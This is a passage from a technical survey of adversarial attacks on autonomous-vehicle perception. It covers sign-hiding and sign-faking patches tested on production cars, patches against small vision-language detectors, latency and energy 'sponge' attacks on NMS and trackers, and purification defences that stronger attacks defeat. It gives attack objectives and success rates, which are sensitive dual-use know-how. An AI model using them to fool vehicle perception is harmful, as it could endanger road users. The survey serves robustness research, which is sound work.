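### Tests on production cars

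Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks could hide signs from production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the computer security conference NDSS 2025. They borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Two could read stop signs, and three could read speed limit signs. The researchers reproduced three attack methods, designed patches for each using two substitute detectors, and drove each car past every relevant sign three times.

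The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, substitute detector, car and sign. The attack failed every time in 28 of them and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which involved hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. The method with the best original result, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

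The two averages measure different things, because the original papers mostly counted individual video frames and this test counted whole drives past a sign. Three failures in a row are also weak evidence about a single combination, since they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 71%. But 84 failures in 84 runs across the 28 combinations would be almost impossible if the attacks generally worked half the time.

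The researchers found a possible reason, which is that most of the cars store the signs they detect. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed it. Because one detection is enough for these cars to store a sign, a patch must hide a real sign throughout the approach, while a fake sign needs to fool the car only once.

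Suppose the approach has $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$. Then, in the researchers' model,

$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

If an attacker had a 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, they would hide a real sign 3.1% of the time but make the car register a fake one 96.9% of the time. When the researchers applied this model to the three hiding attacks on six unfamiliar detectors, the average success rate fell from 39.1% per frame to 12.6% per approach.

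The formulas treat the stretches as independent. If the light on a given day made a patch work throughout the approach or not at all, both probabilities would be 50%. Memory also cannot explain all the results. One car showed no sign of memory and still resisted every attack, while the car the attacks fooled did have it. The patches may have transferred poorly to the manufacturers' models, but the researchers could not inspect the software to check. They could rule out help from maps because they had put up the signs temporarily on the roof of a car park.

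Ma and colleagues later tested their fake signs on cars from two production brands. They drove past the signs ten times in each scenario and cleared the car's memory between runs. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. This fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one, but they also used a newer attack, which may explain part of the difference. They counted a symbol on the display as a success and did not test whether the car would brake.

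### Patches against small vision-language models

Some newer systems locate objects with a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written request such as "detect all people" and writes out the coordinates of a box. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared five such models that are small enough for onboard processors with six detectors. They designed a separate patch for each model, with full access to it, and digitally added the patch to the middle of the person in each test image.

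A patch can also cause a failure just by covering part of the person. To exclude this effect, the researchers counted only images in which the model still located the person behind a plain grey patch. They counted a failure if no predicted box overlapped the correct one by at least half, measured as the shared area divided by the total area of both boxes. They sorted the failures into three types:

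- **Omission:** the model outputs no valid box.
- **Substitution:** the model puts the box around the patch.
- **Displacement:** the model outputs a box that matches neither the person nor the patch.

The table gives results for five of the models on held-out images similar to those used to design the patches, and on street images from the Waymo Open Dataset. All figures are percentages of the images counted.

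| Model | Test images | All failures | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | Similar | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| | Waymo | 86.1 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector that accepts text) | Similar | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| | Waymo | 62.1 | 8.8 | 16.6 | 36.7 |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | Similar | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| | Waymo | 35.4 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 29.5 |
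| PaliGemma 2-3B (vision-language) | Similar | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| | Waymo | 15.4 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | Similar | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| | Waymo | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 38.8 |

On the similar images, failure rates ranged from 9.2% to 57.7% for the vision-language models and from 18.2% to 78.3% for the detectors, so neither type was consistently safer. How a model failed depended largely on how it produces a box. YOLO11s outputs a box only if its confidence passes a threshold, and InternVL3 and PaliGemma must first generate a marker that opens the box. A patch that lowers the confidence or makes the marker less likely can remove the box. Qwen3-VL writes coordinates as ordinary text, so the patches moved its boxes but never removed them.

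On the Waymo images, InternVL3's failure rate fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, but displacement rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. Liang and colleagues consider displacement more dangerous because a missing box signals a failure, whereas a planner may be unable to tell a misplaced box from a correct one.

Their argument is strongest when the planner already has information that someone is there. Every test image contained exactly one person, so an empty output was always wrong. On a real street, an empty output is usually right, and a planner could easily treat a road with an undetected pedestrian as clear. Comparing frames might also reveal a displaced box that jumped around, but the test used single images. A box around the patch would be harder to notice because it would move with the person. It would also be too small. If a planner estimated distance from box height, and the patch were a quarter of the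 person's height, a pedestrian 10 m away would seem to be 40 m away.

Even without a patch, InternVL3 found the person in only 27.6% of the Waymo images, so on these images its ordinary failures were a bigger problem than the attack. When the researchers rephrased the request but kept the same patch, the failure rate of another model, MiniCPM-V 4.6, rose from 9.2% to 42.7%. They did not print any of the patches, so their results show how these models fail under a strong attack but not how often a printed patch would work.

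### Whether tracking and other checks stop attacks

Some researchers regard physical attacks as a practical threat because printed patterns have repeatedly fooled recognisers and, in a few tests, production cars. Others expect the rest of the driving system to correct most of these errors before they affect the car's motion. The evidence supports the second view mainly for patches that hide signs and that attackers designed without accounting for the whole system. The support is much weaker for fake signs or for attackers who know how the system works.

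Tracking is the best-studied check. A tracker links detections of the same object across frames and drops the object only after the detector has missed it several times in a row. If a patch has a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance that the detector misses the sign in all of the next six frames is 53%, and the chance that it misses the sign in all of the next 40 is 1.5%.

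In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested five combinations of attack and detector in a driving simulator. They filmed printed stop signs outdoors to measure how often each detector missed them at each distance, then reproduced those rates in a system with tracking, planning and braking. Four of the five attacks hid the sign between 41% and 71% of the time overall, yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The detectors found the sign often enough before the car had to brake, and the tracker kept track of it.

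The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances that matter for braking, which raised the rate of stop-sign violations by about 70 percentage points on average. They also tested one attack at 35 mph with six combinations of tracker and brake settings. The original version caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and the redesigned one in 98%. Tracking therefore stopped attacks that weren't designed to overcome it, but often failed against those that were. The redesign required full access to the detector, which someone attacking a production car would rarely have.

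Tracking was less effective at protecting pedestrians. When a pedestrian wore a T-shirt with a patch on it, the simulated car hit them in about 47% of runs with the original attack and 82% with the redesigned one. The simulator dropped detections at random within each distance range. Real misses probably come in longer streaks because consecutive frames are so similar, which would make a tracker lose objects more often than these tests suggest.

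There is less evidence about sensor fusion, which combines cameras with other sources such as lidar, radar or maps. Lidar could detect a person whose patched shirt had fooled the camera, but it would help little in reading a printed speed limit. A map could provide the usual limit, but not a temporary one posted that morning. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands with sign recognition and found no evidence that 12 of them used fusion for it. None of the driving tests described here measured how many attacks fusion would stop. Liang and colleagues cite earlier attacks on systems that combine cameras and lidar, so adding a sensor doesn't guarantee protection.

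Some planners compute a path directly from camera images, which may leave no separate list of objects to track or check. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four of these planners using recorded drives. On one drive, the patch attack had a 100% success rate against all four. A random texture also scored 100% on one planner without changing its collision rate, so this metric can exaggerate the danger. Across all the drives, one planner's performance fell by at most 3.3%.

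*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested a similar attack on a physical vehicle, using a phone screen to display patches meant to steer it left, right or straight ahead. The vehicle followed the whole sequence of patches in both test environments. In one, the patch for turning right shifted the steering by 10 degrees on average. The researchers had programmed the vehicle to always go straight, so a simple check of the steering against the planned route could have flagged the turn.

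## Limited compute on the device: late answers and smaller models

Trackers, monitors and image restorers can prevent some errors, but each takes time to run on a computer that has to fit in the vehicle. A late answer can do as much harm as a wrong one, and a model small enough to run in time usually makes more mistakes.

### The budget for one frame

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces a new frame every 33 ms. If the computer must process every frame, one at a time, the restorer, recogniser, tracker and planner must share those 33 ms. If it can skip frames, the limit is the deadline, the longest delay at which a vehicle can still respond safely. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes 100 ms as a widely adopted limit for perception in city driving.

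Memory and power are limited too. A model with a billion weights takes up 4 GB at 32 bits per weight. A processor that draws 60 W uses 2 joules per frame at 30 frames a second. It would empty a robot's 120 watt-hour battery in two hours even if the robot stood still.

Adding processors doesn't necessarily shorten the delay. Two processors that take alternate frames can handle twice as many frames per second, but each frame takes just as long. In a simulation with unlimited graphics processors, *Chanakya* (2021) found that extra processors raised the number of frames handled but did not reduce the delay.

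At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car travels 2 m in 100 ms. If it brakes at 7 m/s² but starts 100 ms late, it is still moving at 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) at the point where it would otherwise have stopped. The delay in detecting a new object can be almost twice the processing time. If a pedestrian steps out just after the computer starts processing a frame that takes 100 ms, that frame doesn't show them, and the first result that includes them arrives almost 200 ms after they stepped out.

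The problem is much worse for very large models. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general-purpose vision-language models on driving a real Toyota Corolla around a 127 m course marked with cones, at no more than 3.5 m/s. The car could keep moving while a model computed its next command. In one development run, it travelled 2.4 m in that time, and the control software then rejected a valid turn because the car's steering was now too far from what the start of the planned path required. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, in 4 minutes and 44 seconds. The paper lists acting on old images among the common causes of failure, along with misjudging which side of a line of cones the lane was on.

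### Scoring an answer when it arrives

Ordinary tests compare a detector's output with the frame it came from, however long the detector took. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed comparing it with the scene as it is when the output is needed. Let $\hat{y}_j$ be the detector's $j$-th output and $s_j$ the time at which it becomes available. At time $t$, the test uses the latest output available,

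$$\varphi(t) = \max\{\,j : s_j < t\,\},$$

and the streaming loss compares that output with the correct answer $y_i$ at each frame time $t_i$:

$$L_{\text{streaming}} = L\big(\{(y_i,\ \hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)})\}_{i=1}^{T}\big)$$

$L$ can be any ordinary measure of error. For example, a detector might draw a perfect box around a pedestrian who is 0.5 m wide and crossing the road at 1.5 m/s. After 100 ms, the person has moved 0.15 m, and the overlap between the box and the person (their shared area divided by their combined area) has dropped from 1 to 0.54. After 700 ms, the person has moved 1.05 m and is entirely outside the box.

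Li and colleagues tested existing detectors on street video at 30 frames a second, using a single graphics processor that is now several generations old. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector and test | Time per frame | All objects | Large objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, ordinary test | 700 ms | 38.0 | 64.3 | 17.0 |
| Accurate detector, streaming test | 700 ms | 6.2 | 9.3 | 0.9 |
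| Fast detector, streaming test | 31 ms | 6.0 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| Intermediate detector, streaming test | 57 ms | 12.0 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| Intermediate detector with better scheduling, streaming test | 57 ms | 13.0 | 26.6 | 1.1 |

The accurate detector lost five-sixths of its score because its answers were 21 frames old. The fast detector kept up with the camera only by shrinking the image to a fifth of its width and height, and it found almost no small objects. The best detector took longer than one frame interval, so engineers who require a detector to finish each frame before the next one arrives may choose a worse model.

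The improved schedule sometimes leaves the processor idle to wait for a newer frame. Suppose frames arrive every 33 ms and the detector needs 53 ms. It finishes the first frame at 53 ms, when the second is already 20 ms old. If it starts on the second frame immediately, it finishes at 107 ms. If it waits for the third frame, which arrives at 67 ms, it finishes at 120 ms. Both results are ready in time for the test at 133 ms, but the one from the third frame shows a more recent scene.

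Forecasting helped more than scheduling. Li and colleagues added a filter that estimates each box's motion and projects the box forward to the current time. The filter took less than 2 ms and raised the score from 13.0 to 16.7. With forecasting, a slower detector that took 93 ms became the best choice and raised the score to 17.8. Unlimited simulated processors raised it only to 20.3. Today's hardware would give higher scores, but a forecast still cannot include a pedestrian who appeared after the last processed frame.

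Forecasting also depends on knowing how long the delay will be. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) points out that if a detector always finishes within one frame interval, the test always compares its output with the next frame. Developers can therefore train the detector to predict where objects will be one frame later. *DaDe* (2022) warns that a detector like this can fail badly if processing runs late, because it can predict only one frame ahead.

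### One pass or many

Sobolewski and colleagues chose GANs to repair the racing car's camera images because a GAN needs only one pass per image, whereas a standard diffusion model needs many. If each pass takes 15 ms, a GAN uses 15% of a 100 ms time budget. A diffusion model with 79 passes would take 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 24 m.

This reason still holds against standard diffusion models but not against all the newer ones. Iizuka and colleagues' restorer needs about three passes, and An and colleagues' large model needs only one. With so few passes, the time per pass matters more than the number of passes, since one pass that takes 200 ms is slower than ten that take 15 ms each. GANs therefore keep a speed advantage only if their generators are also small. Engineers have to measure that advantage on the vehicle's own processor, because a large model that is fast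 in a data centre may not fit in the vehicle's memory.

### What compression does to rare cases

Engineers can shrink a model by quantisation, which stores its numbers with fewer bits, or by pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little. Reducing a billion weights from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory they need from 4 GB to 1 GB. A shrunken model can still miss its deadline. In *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, an 8-bit version of the onboard model was much faster than the original, but processing a frame and transmitting the result still took 198.9 ms, nearly twice the limit.

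Compression slightly changes the scores a recogniser gives each class. Whether this changes the label depends on the gap between the two highest scores. Suppose compression shifts the gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The label will almost never change for an image with a gap of 3, but it will change 16% of the time for an image with a gap of 0.5. Small gaps are probably more common for rare classes and unusual images, because the training data contained fewer similar examples.

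Overall accuracy can hide this damage. If cyclists make up 1% of all objects and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Compressed models usually get some further training, and if that raised accuracy on everything else by 0.2 points, overall accuracy would be almost unchanged.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues found that pruned image classifiers could keep nearly the same overall accuracy while doing disproportionately worse on a small set of classes and images, many of them atypical.

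More recent tests of compression don't always measure its effect on rare classes. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) pruned networks that recognise a person's activity from motion sensors. Removing 10% of the neurons reduced energy use and delay with little change in accuracy, while heavier pruning made the networks less accurate. They measured accuracy over all activities together, so accuracy on a rare activity could have fallen much more than the average.

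Engineers can check for this by running the original and compressed models on the same images and counting the changed labels in each class. But the test set has to contain enough cyclists, and compression may do the most damage on kinds of images that nobody collected.

### When the delay depends on the scene

Many perception systems take longer on some frames than on others, even without an attacker. *ADPerf* (2025) measured the obstacle-detection modules of two driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found that they slowed down as they detected more objects. A car could therefore react most slowly on a crowded street, where it has the most people to avoid.

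An attacker can exploit this by making the scene seem crowded. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) attacks non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicate detections. A detector such as YOLO produces thousands of candidate boxes for each image, often several for one object. After software discards the boxes with low confidence, NMS keeps the most confident remaining box, removes any others that overlap it too much, and repeats with the rest.

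NMS finishes quickly when many boxes overlap, because each round removes several. When none overlap, a simple version compares every pair, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ boxes, or about 5,000 for 101 boxes and 180 million for 19,000.

Shapira and colleagues searched for a single pattern $P$ that would create many false boxes when added to any frame:

$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{max objects}} + \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3\,\ell_{\text{overlap}}\big]$$

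The first term rewards the pattern for pushing more candidates past the confidence threshold. The second rewards small boxes, which are less likely to overlap. The third rewards keeping the detector's original boxes, so a monitor that only checks for missing objects may not detect the attack.

The attack increased processing time by 45%, while the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a separate video test, the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 frames a second. Each frame therefore took about 38 ms longer, in which time a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 0.75 m. Without the third term, 19,200 candidates reached non-maximum suppression (NMS), but the detector found only 18% of the original objects. Random patterns of the same strength did not slow the detector down.

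### Measured slowdowns

The Phantom Sponges pattern was digital, so an attacker would need access to the camera feed. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews later attacks, which reached other parts of the system, some of them from outside the vehicle. Groundswell overloads NMS, while SlowTrack and TrackFlood overload the tracker. SlowPerception overloads both by projecting patterns into the scene. CP-FREEZER sends harmful messages to a vehicle that combines its own sensor data with data from other vehicles.

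| Attack | Reported slowdown | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Groundswell | From 15.2 to 41.4 ms, with 18% of objects still detected; to 24.0 ms, with 64% | Digital images, desktop processor |
| SlowTrack | Tracking 454 times slower, all camera processing 28 times slower | Digital changes, simulated driving |
| SlowPerception | Average delay of 2.5 s | Projector, simulated driving |
| TrackFlood | 1.09 to 1.47 times slower with weak changes, up to 13.5 times with strong ones | Digital images, onboard processor |
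| CP-FREEZER | More than 90 times slower, over 3 s per frame | Vehicle test bed |

A large slowdown in one stage may hardly delay the whole system. Groundswell increased the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000. The simple version of NMS would then make about 36,000 times as many comparisons, yet total processing time rose only 2.7 times. Graphics processors can make many comparisons at once, and the detector's main network took no longer than before.

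Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose that a stage normally takes a share $f$ of the total time $T$, and that an attack makes it $A$ times slower. If the stages run one after another, the total becomes $1 + f(A-1)$ times as long, and the system misses a deadline $D$ only if

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}.$$

If a system takes 40 ms in total and the tracker accounts for 6% of that time, the tracker has to become more than 26 times slower for the system to miss a 100 ms deadline. A tenfold slowdown would raise the total to only 62 ms, but a 454-fold slowdown, as in the SlowTrack tests, would raise it to 1.1 seconds. In those tests, the simulated car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks.

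There are good reasons to doubt that attacks on NMS are practical. Gu and colleagues report that Monteuuis and colleagues independently re-evaluated four such attacks, including Phantom Sponges. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, and the universal patterns stopped working on a different dataset. Monteuuis and colleagues also concluded from timing tests that the attacks could not push NMS past a limit of 100 to 500 ms on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, the attacks could delay YOLOv5 by 2 seconds. These results are weaker evidence about systems with tighter time limits, and they do not cover attacks on the tracker.

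Trackers are more exposed because they carry false objects from one frame to the next. On an onboard processor, SlowTrack increased the average number of tracked objects from about 20 to almost 1,700.

### Limiting the work

A limit on how many boxes or tracks a system processes can protect it even if the system does not recognise the attack. The limit has to apply before the compute-heavy step. A common YOLO setting instead limits the number of boxes that NMS outputs. Reducing this limit from 300 to 10 left only 6 to 8 boxes per image under the four NMS attacks, but NMS had already run by then, so the result does not show that it ran any faster. The lower limit would also discard detections of real people in a crowded street.

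TrackShield, a defence that Gu and colleagues review, limits the number of tracks and detections before the tracker matches them, and removes tracks that are probably false. Under the SlowTrack attack, it reduced tracking time from 140 ms to 6 ms and the share of frames that missed a 50 ms deadline from 100% to 0.7%. It added about 1 ms per frame. But the tracker's accuracy remained poor under attack, and the researchers did not test an attacker who had adapted to the defence. In a different tracker, TrackShield could not shorten a step that ran before the limit was applied and took nearly 11 seconds.

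Other defences change the model or its input. Training a detector on attacked images raised its speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a small onboard processor. JPEG compression removed most of the false boxes in several tests. In a different kind of system, which sends difficult images to a remote server, adaptive attackers defeated all twelve simple image filters tested, including JPEG. Gu and colleagues found no defence that limits an attack's effect across the whole system.

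A car that misses a processing deadline may hit someone if it keeps driving on its last result, but if it stops safely every time, an attacker can strand it by slowing its processing.

### Attacks on energy use

Some processors save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Many networks produce plenty of zeros because their rectifiers replace negative values with zero. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, found that images with large flat areas produce fewer zeros. A filter that detects edges or textures responds weakly to a flat area, so its outputs cluster around zero. The next layer often shifts this cluster slightly upwards, which leaves the rectifier few negative values to replace.

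In the ResNet-18 classifier, 59% of the values after the rectifiers were non-zero for ordinary photographs, compared with 71% for almost uniform images. Even if energy use were proportional to the number of non-zero values, it would rise by only 20%. Gu and colleagues cite a later study that measured an increase of at most about 3% in the image classifiers it tested. For the 100 ordinary photographs with the fewest zeros, 68% of the values were non-zero, so a camera pointed at thick fog or a blank wall might use slightly more energy without any attack.

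An attacker who controls a model's training can build the waste into the model. Hasan and colleagues did this by rewarding their activity-recognition networks for producing non-zero values:

$$L_{\text{sponge}} = L - \lambda E$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss and $E$ approximates the number of non-zero values. Energy use and delay increased, and pruning reduced both. The researchers ran the networks on a desktop computer, and some energy readings were too small for their software to measure, so the results are only rough evidence about battery life in a wearable device.

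### Fixed or variable cost

Engineers can avoid some of these attacks by using a network that does the same calculations for every image. Some newer detectors work without NMS and always produce a fixed number of predictions. When TrackFlood attacked three of them, the detectors' running time changed by no more than 1%, although the trackers behind them still slowed down. A typical GAN restorer also does a fixed amount of computation, but if it adds false texture that looks like small objects, it could give the recogniser and tracker more to process. None of the attack studies described here tested this.

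A network with a fixed amount of computation per frame uses as much on an empty road as on a crowded junction in the rain. Systems that vary the amount are designed to avoid wasting computation on easy frames. *Perceive What Matters* (2026) describes a scheduler that runs an object detector and a body-pose model only when a frame seems to require them. It reduced the average delay by up to 27.5% compared with running both on every frame, but the reduction was smaller when more frames required them.

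An attacker may be able to cancel such savings. For example, some networks stop computing once their confidence is high enough, and an attack called DeepSloth kept their confidence low, which removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of stopping early. A car that has to meet its deadline on every frame still needs a processor fast enough for the frames that take the most computation. Using less computation on easy frames then saves energy but doesn't allow a cheaper processor.

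Taking longer over a hard image doesn't always help either. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) compared driving decisions based on low- and high-resolution detection. When the higher resolution changed the quality of a decision, it made the decision worse in 34% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset and driving system. In one example, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the low-resolution one had missed, but the system misjudged the bus's position and braked hard, although the bus was not in the car's path.

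## Spending more compute on each input

If the processor has time left before the deadline, engineers can use it to clean the current image with a generative model, run the recogniser several times and combine the answers, adjust the model to the images it receives, or let a vision-language model reason before it answers. Researchers have studied most of these methods as defences against adversarial inputs. Many early results made the defences look more effective than they were, because the test attacks used much less computation than a determined attacker could.

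### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed replacing each image with the closest one that a GAN can generate. They trained the GAN on clean images and then processed each input $x$ as follows:

1. Draw $R$ random noise vectors.
2. From each vector, take $L$ steps of gradient descent on the reconstruction error $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$.
3. Keep the vector $z^*$ with the smallest error.
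4. Classify $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$.

AnoGAN and Defense-GAN run similar searches, but AnoGAN uses the remaining mismatch as its output, while Defense-GAN uses the reconstruction. A generator trained on clean digits can reproduce pen strokes but should be unable to reproduce the faint pattern an attacker has added, so the reconstruction should omit it. Restarting the search matters because gradient descent can get stuck at a poor match, such as a 3 when the input is an 8.

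The table gives the accuracy of a digit classifier with this defence. The attack was black-box and could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range.

| Starts ($R$) | Steps per start ($L$) | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 100 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 20 | 100 | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 10 | 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

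More starts helped throughout. More steps helped on clean images, but accuracy on attacked images peaked at around 400 to 800 steps and then fell. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search begins to reproduce parts of the attacker's pattern. A search with 10 starts of 200 steps took about 0.68 seconds for one small digit on a single graphics processor of the time, nearly seven times the 100 ms limit for city driving.

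Mode dropping can make the defence remove real content along with the attack. The generator's closest match to a cyclist may be an empty cycle lane, and the classifier will then label the empty lane. Extra steps and restarts cannot fix this, because the search only covers images the generator can make. Even on simple pictures of clothing, the reconstructions differed noticeably from the originals. With 200 steps and no attack, a classifier trained on reconstructions scored 91.5%, compared with 83.7% for one trained on the original pictures.

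### Attacking around the search

Samangouei and colleagues also tested white-box attacks, under which one digit classifier still scored about 99%. They argued that an attacker would have to trace each pixel's effect through all $L$ steps of the search, which is impractical when $L$ is large.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that the attacker can skip this calculation. Let $r$ be the search, $h$ the classifier and $\ell$ its loss. Because a good reconstruction looks like its input, $r(x)\approx x$, the attacker can treat the search as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient:

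$$\nabla_x\, \ell\big(h(r(x)),y\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_u\, \ell\big(h(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=r(x)}$$

The attacker runs the search normally, finds the pixel changes that would most harm the classification of the reconstruction, and makes those changes to the input. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. This method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on digits to 55%.

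Athalye and colleagues then considered a perfect search, one that always finds the closest image the generator can make. They looked for a noise vector whose image resembles $x$ but gets the wrong label:

$$\min_z\; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell_{\text{attack}}\big(G(z)\big)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the classifier is wrong. They found such an image every time, in under a minute, and the average change was only 1.46 times as large as for an undefended classifier. A perfect search would return this image unchanged, so accuracy would be 0%. The real search changed the image slightly, which undid the attack. Some of Defense-GAN's remaining protection therefore came from errors in its search, and a more thorough search could protect less.

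### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models can also remove an attacker's pattern from an input, without searching for a noise vector. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, adds random noise to the input and then removes the noise with a pretrained diffusion model. The added noise should mask the attacker's pattern, and the model should restore only what natural images normally contain.

If too little noise is added, part of the pattern survives. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) points out that too much noise may make the model lose details that identify the object or even draw a different one. Purification therefore carries the same risk of invented detail as other forms of restoration. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that accuracy on clean images fell as more noise was added, and that a moderate amount gave the best accuracy under attack.

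DiffPure's developers reported an accuracy of 70.64% under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. But they approximated the attack's gradients, because the ordinary method stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoided the approximation by saving only the image after each step and recomputing the other results when calculating the gradients. This takes longer but gives exact gradients.

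The next table gives their results for changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. It includes a defence that cleans the image with an energy-based model, another kind of generative model. "One run" means a single random purification, and "50 runs" means the classifier's scores were averaged over 50 purifications.

| Purifier | Clean, one run | Clean, 50 runs | Attacked, one run | Attacked, 50 runs |
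|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure type | 89.0% | 93.3% | 45.7% | 42.8% |
| Diffusion with discrete steps (DDPM) | 85.7% | 92.9% | 40.2% | 35.3% |
| Energy-based | 72.2% | 85.7% | 7.8% | 6.1% |

Averaging raised accuracy on clean images but lowered it on attacked ones for all three purifiers. A majority vote over five runs, with only two plausible labels, shows how this can happen. If single runs label a clean image correctly 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. If an attack lowers single-run accuracy on another image to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Repetition makes the system more likely to output whichever label is more common in single runs, so it helps only when that label is right.

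Much of the protection that diffusion purifiers provide seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attacks in which the attacker knew the random numbers and concluded that the purifiers mostly evade the attack's direction and do little to remove its pattern. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purification rarely restores the original input and more often smooths or redirects the attacker's changes.

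*PurSAMERE* (2026) reports a higher figure, 69.08% on CIFAR-10 for a new purifier, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier method under the same attack. That attack was BPDA with 20 steps and fixed random numbers. Fixing the random numbers makes the test stricter, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that BPDA works poorly against diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images too much for BPDA's approximation $r(x)\approx x$ to hold. If the new purifier also changes its inputs substantially, 69% may be too high. Wesego and Rooshenas similarly warn that purifiers that optimise the image step by step can look far more robust than they are if the attack does not follow the gradient through those steps.

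### How cheap attacks flatter a defence

A single gradient is unreliable when the defence is random. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel increases the classifier's loss by 1 unit on average, but the estimate from one purification run has a standard deviation of 5. An attacker who uses one run will choose the right direction only 58% of the time. Averaging 20 runs raises this to 81%, and averaging 100 runs raises it to 98%. A test with one run per step could therefore make the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can get a better estimate by using more runs.

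That estimate takes a lot of compute. If a purifier takes 100 denoising steps, an attack with 100 updates and 20 purifier runs per update needs 200,000 steps for one image, and the attacker has to compute gradients through all of them. The defender needs only 100 steps per image but has to run them on every frame, whereas an attacker may need to design a patch only once.

Athalye and colleagues describe a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over many random resizings and paddings reduced the accuracy to 0%. Seven of the nine defences examined in the paper relied on making gradients hard to use, and the highest accuracy that any of the seven retained was Defense-GAN's 55%. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes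 ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second, so a test should not artificially limit the attacker's computation.

Later tests confirm that the attack budget matters. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes longer attacks on two purifiers that protect software agents reading web-shop pages. Extending the attack to 180 iterations lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and the other's by 15. The test covered only 20 pages, so both figures are uncertain, but a shorter attack could clearly have overstated one purifier's robustness more than the other's.

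*Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack that left a diffusion purifier with 69% accuracy, no lower than without an attack. Another attack reduced accuracy to an average of 28.1%, but took two data-centre processors two days. This second attack apparently targeted a weaker version with only nine denoising steps, so the extra computation may not explain the whole difference. The computation required also keeps tests small. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion purifier, reports accuracy under attack on 512 images, so a result near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

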